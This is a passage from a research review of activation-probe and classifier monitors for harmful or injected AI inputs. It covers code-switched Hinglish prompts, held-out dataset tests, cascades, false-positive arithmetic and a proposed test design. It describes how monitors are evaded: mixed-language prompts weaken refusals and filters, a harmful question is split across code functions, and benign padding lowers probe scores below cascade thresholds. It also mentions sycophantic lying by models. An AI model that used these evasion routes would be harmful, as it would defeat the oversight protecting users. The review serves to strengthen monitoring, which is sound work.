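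| Mistral 7B | Answer | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.939 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompt | 0.962 | 0.943 | 0.876 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Answer | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.934 |

Probes trained on a single language scored between 0.876 and 0.991. The largest loss compared with a probe trained on Hinglish was 0.086, for Qwen's English probe at the end of the prompt. The other losses were below 0.05, and five of the twelve transferred probes did better than the Hinglish one. These results count against any general claim that probes fail when inputs mix concepts.

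This mixture is also easier for a probe than a harmful request in a harmless document, because the faithful and unfaithful answers that the probe separates contain the same mix of languages. If mixing languages adds the same vector to every activation, it shifts all the scores equally and leaves the AUROC unchanged. A monitor with a transferred threshold could still fail after such a shift, but Singh didn't test such a monitor.

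### How strong is the Hinglish result?

The Hindi-trained probes had an advantage because Singh made the Hinglish items from the same Hindi items used to train those probes. A probe could do well partly by recognising questions that the model tends to get right. Singh always tested the Hinglish-trained probes on items left out of their training, which could explain why four of the six Hindi-trained probes beat them. A fairer test would keep both versions of each question on the same side of the train-test split. The English-trained probes are less affected, though some of the Hinglish questions have English counterparts in their training data.

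Mistral's results are especially uncertain because less than 1% of its answers were faithful in either Hindi or Hinglish. It gave 17 faithful answers out of 2,242 in Hindi and at most 22 in Hinglish. With about 20 faithful answers, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by about 0.05, as large as most of the differences in the table. A small neural network trained on the same end-of-prompt Hinglish activations as the linear probe scored 0.699, compared with the probe's 0.893, probably because it overfitted to so few examples.

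Every English-trained probe did better on Hinglish than on English. For Llama at the end of the prompt, the AUROC was 0.898 on Hinglish and 0.769 on English. Singh suggests that correct and incorrect answers may be easier to tell apart when a model works in a language it handles poorly, but warns that label imbalance makes the high scores less reliable.

The labels may be part of the reason. A word-matching rule marks a correct English answer wrong if the reference answer is in Hindi. Singh describes replacing words in the passages and questions. If the reference answers stayed in Hindi, a model that copied the right English word from a mixed passage would also be marked wrong. Correct answers in the wrong language could help explain why Mistral's rate of faithful answers fell from 61% in English to under 1% in Hindi and Hinglish.

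Hindi-trained probes could then score well by detecting the language of the answer. English-trained probes probably couldn't learn this cue, but the rule also penalises answers that are wordier than the reference, and wordiness may be easy to detect in any language. Singh expects label errors to affect all three language conditions similarly. Checking a sample of the answers by hand would show whether they do.

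The mixed text is also more regular than real Hinglish. People switch languages at less predictable points than a dictionary program does, and they often type Hindi in Latin letters, as in the prompts in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025). Singh tried to get natural examples but couldn't access the datasets. Hindi-trained probes transferred better than English-trained ones on all three models, perhaps also because Singh's text keeps most of the original Hindi.

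The evidence from Llama is the most convincing because about 24% of its Hinglish answers were faithful. Its English-trained probes scored only 0.025 and 0.034 below the Hinglish-trained ones. Mixing languages therefore seems to lower probe scores only slightly for this kind of text, though the doubts about the labels apply to Llama too.

### Harmful prompts in two languages

A literature search in December 2026 found no test of an activation probe on code-switched harmful prompts, though evaluations of some multilingual detectors may include one. The closest results cover many languages, but with each prompt in a single language. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on activations from Llama 3.3 70B to detect harmful prompts. They chose the layer where the activations for a sentence and its translation were most similar, relative to those for unrelated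 sentences, so that what the classifier learned in one language would carry over to others.

The classifier was 86% accurate on average across 53 natural languages, although its training data covered only about half the languages in the study. If the chosen layer represents meaning in much the same way in every language, a prompt that mixes languages should be no harder to classify than a translated one. But the test sets that Verma and colleagues list don't include any code-switched prompts.

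There is more evidence on guard models, which take the text itself as input. In the *PolyGuard* (2025) tests, all of them except Llama Guard 3 did considerably worse on a set of code-switched prompts than on the English versions. That set is extreme because its prompts mix ten languages. *MrGuard* (2025) combines English with only one other language, which it describes as closer to real use. On a second dataset in the *PolyGuard* tests, the guard models did better on code-switched prompts than on fully translated ones, though still worse than on English. The remaining English words may make mixed prompts easier to classify.

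The effect is smaller for mixed prompts that people write themselves. For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants wrote code-mixed prompts to test the safety of image generators. A safety filter passed 2.13% of the prompts as written but flagged the same prompts after they were translated into English. That percentage is of all the prompts, including harmless ones, so the filter must have missed a higher share of the harmful prompts because of mixing.

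Code-switching can also weaken a model's refusals. The survey *Code Mixologist* (2026) describes research in which models often complied with mixed-language requests that they would refuse in English. They complied more often as the prompts included more languages, especially ones with little training data. A probe on the models' activations could still detect the harm if the models recognise it but their refusal training doesn't extend to mixed text. If they comply because they fail to recognise the harm, the probe is likely to miss it too.

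## Which changes make a runtime monitor more reliable on mixed inputs?

Some changes each help a lot with one kind of mixture. Pooling over short windows or training on long prompts helps a probe find a short harmful passage. Training on matched pairs helps it judge requests on a dangerous topic, and training only on runs with injected text helps it detect commitment. To choose among these, an operator has to know which mixtures will cause errors. More general remedies are to add varied training data, change what the probe reads, or add a second monitor.

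### Training on more datasets

A probe trained on many sources should have fewer shortcuts available. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested this with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, injected instructions, ordinary harmless prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). In a standard test, the training and test examples come from the same datasets. Fomin also trained probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

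| Model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The standard test overstated the AUROC by 8 to 16.5 points. Part of the gap may arise because the held-out figure combines scores from separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by 1 to 25 points on the six that have their own test sets. When each dataset was held out, the Llama probe missed 57% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and flagged 17% of the harmless emails in a collection from the company Enron. In one agent benchmark, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

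Fomin merged two similar datasets for this test, leaving 17. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier could tell from the Llama activations which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, and for these eleven datasets, knowing the dataset is enough to know the label. Adding another dataset with only one kind of prompt gives the probe one more source to recognise, but no malicious and harmless prompts from that source to tell apart.

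This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also large on datasets that contain both classes. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source dataset changed the held-out results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the directions that best identified the dataset, probably because those directions also carried information about harm.

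Truthfulness probes did better when their training data covered the tasks they were tested on. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model had answered a question correctly, using seven sets of questions that included general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. A probe trained on six sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that seventh set. A more complex design, with 16 small networks and a component that chose between them, did no better. But a single probe trained on all seven sets did almost as well as the probes trained separately on each set.

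*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes for ordinary true and false statements were nearly useless (AUROC about 0.55) for detecting sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. One direction can therefore cover different cases, but the training data may need to include each of them. This suggests adding mixed inputs to a harm monitor's training data instead of more pure datasets.

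A more cautious threshold is a poor substitute for such examples. Azizian and colleagues tried conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate if new inputs resemble those examples. On held-out tasks, the strictest version cut the share of wrong answers accepted as correct from 34% to 9%, but it also cut the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

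### Adding examples from deployment

Training on a few examples from the setting where the monitor will run can help considerably. McKenzie and colleagues first trained their high-stakes probe on synthetic messages, then continued training on labelled examples from outside datasets. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the mean AUROC. With more examples, the probe outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted to do the same job. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 deployment examples.

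Those 32 examples may be hard to find. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, an operator would have to label about 160,000 random requests to get 16 harmful ones. Labeling only the requests that the current probe scores highly would take much less work, but it would leave out the mixtures that the probe misses. Writing new mixed examples avoids this problem, though they may differ from real ones.

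Before this extra training, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes messages at a false positive rate of 1%, and the best language model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should act alone when a false alarm directly affects a user. They measured the benefit of training on deployment examples in AUROC, which doesn't show how much that training would raise the 43%.

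They also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand, and some of the probe's failures on them involved mixtures. The Barcelona itinerary lowered the score of the request for harassment instructions that followed it. The word "emergency" made a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit look high-stakes. In a message about a signal jammer, the probe gave "jammer" a high harm score but put most of its attention on "research" and "purposes", so it classified the message as low-stakes. Benign words can therefore draw an attention probe's attention away from a harmful word, even in a short prompt.

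A probe can still flag harmless requests on a topic after training on similar ones. At Google, Kramár and colleagues included harmless cybersecurity requests, labelled by experts, in their training data. The probe they selected still flagged 6.7% of new requests of this kind, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. The data they used to set the threshold contained no such requests. Adding some would at least let an operator see this false-positive rate when choosing the threshold.

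### Asking the model to classify the input

Another change is to add an instruction to the prompt and read the activation at the end of it, similar to Anthropic's appended question about biological weapons. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), Tillman and Mossing found that a probe used with a prompt describing the task matched or outperformed a plain last-token probe in each of four tests on unfamiliar data. Probes on autoencoder features did worse than the plain probe in two of the four.

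David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the instruction matters. Both work for Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. They used 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and again held out one at a time during training. One instruction was to classify the input as malicious or benign, another gave only the meaningless labels A and B, and a third was just to read the message carefully. The table shows averages over the nine benchmarks with malicious prompts. The last column is the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

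| Appended instruction | AUROC change, Llama | AUROC change, Qwen | AUROC change, Gemma | Caught at 1%, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 31% |
| Read carefully | −0.4 points | +0.8 | +0.6 | 22% |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | 22% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | 51% |

The two classification instructions raised Llama's AUROC by nearly the same amount, but only the one that named the real classes improved detection at a strict threshold. With the labels A and B, the probe caught fewer attacks than with no instruction, even though it ranked prompts better overall. Detection at 1% is a noisy measure, but the probe caught more attacks with the real class names than with A and B on all nine benchmarks for both Llama and Gemma. On Qwen, naming the classes made almost no difference to detection.

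For probes that pool over many tokens, the benefit depends less on what the instruction says. On the main layers tested, appending an unrelated fact about the ocean gave roughly half or more of the improvement that the malicious-or-benign instruction gave, so much of that improvement may come from having extra text after the prompt.

The instruction is only 29 tokens long, so processing it takes little computation. The system can process it on a temporary branch and then discard that branch, which leaves the model's answer to the user unchanged. However, David and Fomin tested only chat-style prompts and compared malicious prompts with a general pool of harmless ones. Their results don't show whether the instruction helps with long documents or with harmless prompts on the same topics as the malicious ones.

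Appending an instruction may be less reliable on long documents if the probe reads only the last token. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied a detector that compares a prompt's activation with those of labelled examples. Its average AUROC for harmful content fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on those above 1,000, which Ronchetti attributes partly to representing a whole document by the vector at its last token. Instructions also don't always make probes generalize. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to judge truth helped arithmetic probes transfer to simple factual statements, but the probes still failed on harder tasks.

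### Monitoring the reply

Some mixtures become easier to recognise once the model starts to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) describes an attack in which the user hides pieces of a harmful question in separate functions of a computer program and asks the model to reassemble them. No piece is harmful alone, but the model has to combine them in its reply.

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a single classifier that evaluates the reply as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The old rate would give about four in 226,000 queries, so the improvement could be due to chance. The new classifier also needed about 50% more compute, so the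 researchers looked for designs that needed less.

A monitor can also use labels for smaller parts of a conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that having one label per turn or conversation makes it hard to tell whether a probe distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless reply. The paper's probe scores every token and caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new agent runs, with a threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless runs. Running the probe on an additional GPU reduced one serving system's output speed by 0.6%.

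The 93.1% is calculated over chunks, while the 5% is calculated over whole runs. A harmless run with many chunks has many chances to cause an alarm, so the two figures can't be combined to find the share of alarms that are correct. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes the related point that a good probe score does not establish a valid alarm. It treats the unit that triggers the alarm, the data used to set the threshold, and the transfer to new conditions as separate things to check.

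### What a 1% false positive rate means in use

Suppose a service handles a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor will catch 95 harmful requests and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be correct.

Suppose that 10,000 of the harmless requests are legitimate work on the dangerous topic, and that the monitor blocks 70% of them, which is close to the lowest rate Schwarz measured on the primary matched pairs.

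| Requests | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Legitimate, same topic | 10,000 | 70% | 7,000 |
| Other harmless | 989,900 | 1% | 9,899 |

Same-topic work makes up 1% of the traffic but causes 41% of the false alarms. The service would be close to unusable for the people who do this work. A test on ordinary harmless prompts would not reveal the problem, because the monitor still flags only 1% of those.

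False alarms concentrate this way in practice, though the 70% figure is specific to Schwarz's probes. Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's earlier classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in a harder, specialist test. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on such questions, so part of the problem was the classifiers' limited ability.

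For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor in the example could raise only 95 false alarms in a million requests, a false positive rate of just under 0.01%. The activation probes tested so far have much higher false positive rates on difficult inputs. Even a monitor that seems accurate in tests may raise too many false alarms if each one blocks a user. But 17,000 alarms in a million requests may be manageable if each one only triggers a second check.

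### Sending uncertain cases to a second monitor

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on every input and an expensive one on selected inputs. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for a probe's score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone. A cheaper setting still did better than the language model at about one-fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide.

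Anthropic's cascade has a single threshold for escalation. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. The system ran in the background without refusing anything, but the combined score would have led to refusals in 0.05% of all exchanges. In a separate test with about 198,000 attempts to break the system, attackers found one serious weakness.

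Combining monitors works best when they make different mistakes. Anthropic's probe and its second classifier ranked attempted attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did. The differences were larger in Fomin's tests, where Llama Guard caught 97% of direct harmful requests but only 27% of injected instructions in emails, code and other documents. A probe with a similar false positive rate caught 65% of the direct requests and 53% of the injected instructions. Flagging every input that either monitor flags would catch more of both, but the false positive rate could be as high as about 7%, the sum of the two monitors' rates.

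Reliability also depends on which requests the monitor sends to the language model. McKenzie and colleagues send those whose scores are closest to the median. This makes sense on their test sets, where half of the messages are high-stakes and the median falls between the two classes. In traffic with 100 harmful requests per million, the median request is harmless, so the language model would mostly check ordinary requests. A live system needs thresholds based on how harmful each kind of error is, or on how many requests it can check.

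A cascade cannot correct a probe's mistake unless it sends the input to the language model. In the earlier example with *h* and *b*, suppose it sends only inputs that score between −0.5 and 0.5. A purely harmful input scores 1, so the system flags it. An equal mixture scores 0 and goes to the language model, which may recognise the harm. But if the benign content is twice as strong as the harmful content, the score is −1 and the input passes without reaching the language model. The more the benign content outweighs the harmful content, the lower the score and the safer the input appears.

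The first monitor therefore limits how many harmful mixtures the whole system can catch. If 30% of them score below the lower threshold, the cascade catches at most 70%, however good the language model is. Lowering that threshold lets the cascade catch more but sends more harmless requests to the language model. Improving the probe through better pooling or training on mixtures can let the cascade catch more without sending on more harmless requests.

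The second monitor can be unreliable too, since long benign text also causes language models to miss harmful passages. Its reliability also depends on its prompt. Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge with four prompts, and the model caught between 11% and 93% of injected instructions. The prompt with the highest detection rate also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection.

When misses are rare, testing a monitor on known mixtures is much more informative than having the language model check a random sample of low-scoring requests. Suppose that 945,000 of a million requests score too low for a second check and that 20 of those are harmful. A random 1% sample would contain 9,450 requests but, on average, only 0.2 harmful ones. The operator would find about one miss for every five million requests the monitor screens.

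### A test for mixed inputs

The design below combines controls from several studies, none of which ran the full design. Chen and colleagues varied length, position and surrounding text, Biswas added length-matched padding, and Schwarz used matched pairs. The sizes are suggestions.

| What changes | Versions to compare | What the comparison separates |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Neither kind, benign only, harmful only, both | The effect of each kind of content |
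| Share | A 50-token harmful passage in 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens | Weak detection from dilution |
| Position | Start, middle, end | Failures that depend on order |
| Surrounding text | Coherent document, neutral padding, repeated harmful passage | Meaning, length and dilution |
| Aim | Harmful and legitimate requests in matched pairs | A dangerous topic from a harmful request |
| Language | Original, full translation, code-switched | Mixing languages from translating |

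In the content row, inputs with neither kind contain only neutral text, and all four versions should have the same length. The tester can then calculate how much the benign content changes the score with and without harmful content:

change with harm = *s*(both) − *s*(harmful only)
change without harm = *s*(benign only) − *s*(neither).

For the probe *h* − *b*, adding benign content (raising *b* from 0 to 1) changes the score by 0 − 1 = −1 when *h* = 1 and by −1 − 0 = −1 when *h* = 0. The two changes are equal, so the effect is additive, and a test of benign content alone would have predicted it. If the two changes differ, the concepts interact, and only a test of the combination can measure the result. The tester should compare scores before converting them to values between 0 and 1, because the conversion alone can create a difference.

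The language row needs both harmful and harmless versions to show whether mixing languages shifts all the scores past a transferred threshold. For agents, the harmful cases should also include attacks that the agent resists, and harmless inserted text should serve as a control.

The tester should set the threshold beforehand on data from other sources and keep it the same for every combination of conditions. Refitting it for each combination would hide the shifts that cause failures in use. Refitted results are still worth reporting separately, because they show whether a better threshold could solve the problem. All versions of one request should stay on the same side of the train-test split. Holding out entire source datasets makes the test stricter.

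The number of inputs limits how precisely each cell can measure an error rate. If a monitor flags none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, its false positive rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms, which is feasible for ordinary traffic but hardly for hand-checked pairs. Cells with 100 inputs can still reveal large failures, since 10 misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 5% to 18%.

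Finally, the results need to stay separate for each cell. Google's overall error measure heavily weights false alarms on ordinary traffic, which is reasonable for a service where attacks are rare. The attention probe trained on short prompts had a lower error on this measure than the MultiMax probe (3.5% versus 5.4%), even though it missed most of the long attacks and the MultiMax probe missed almost none.
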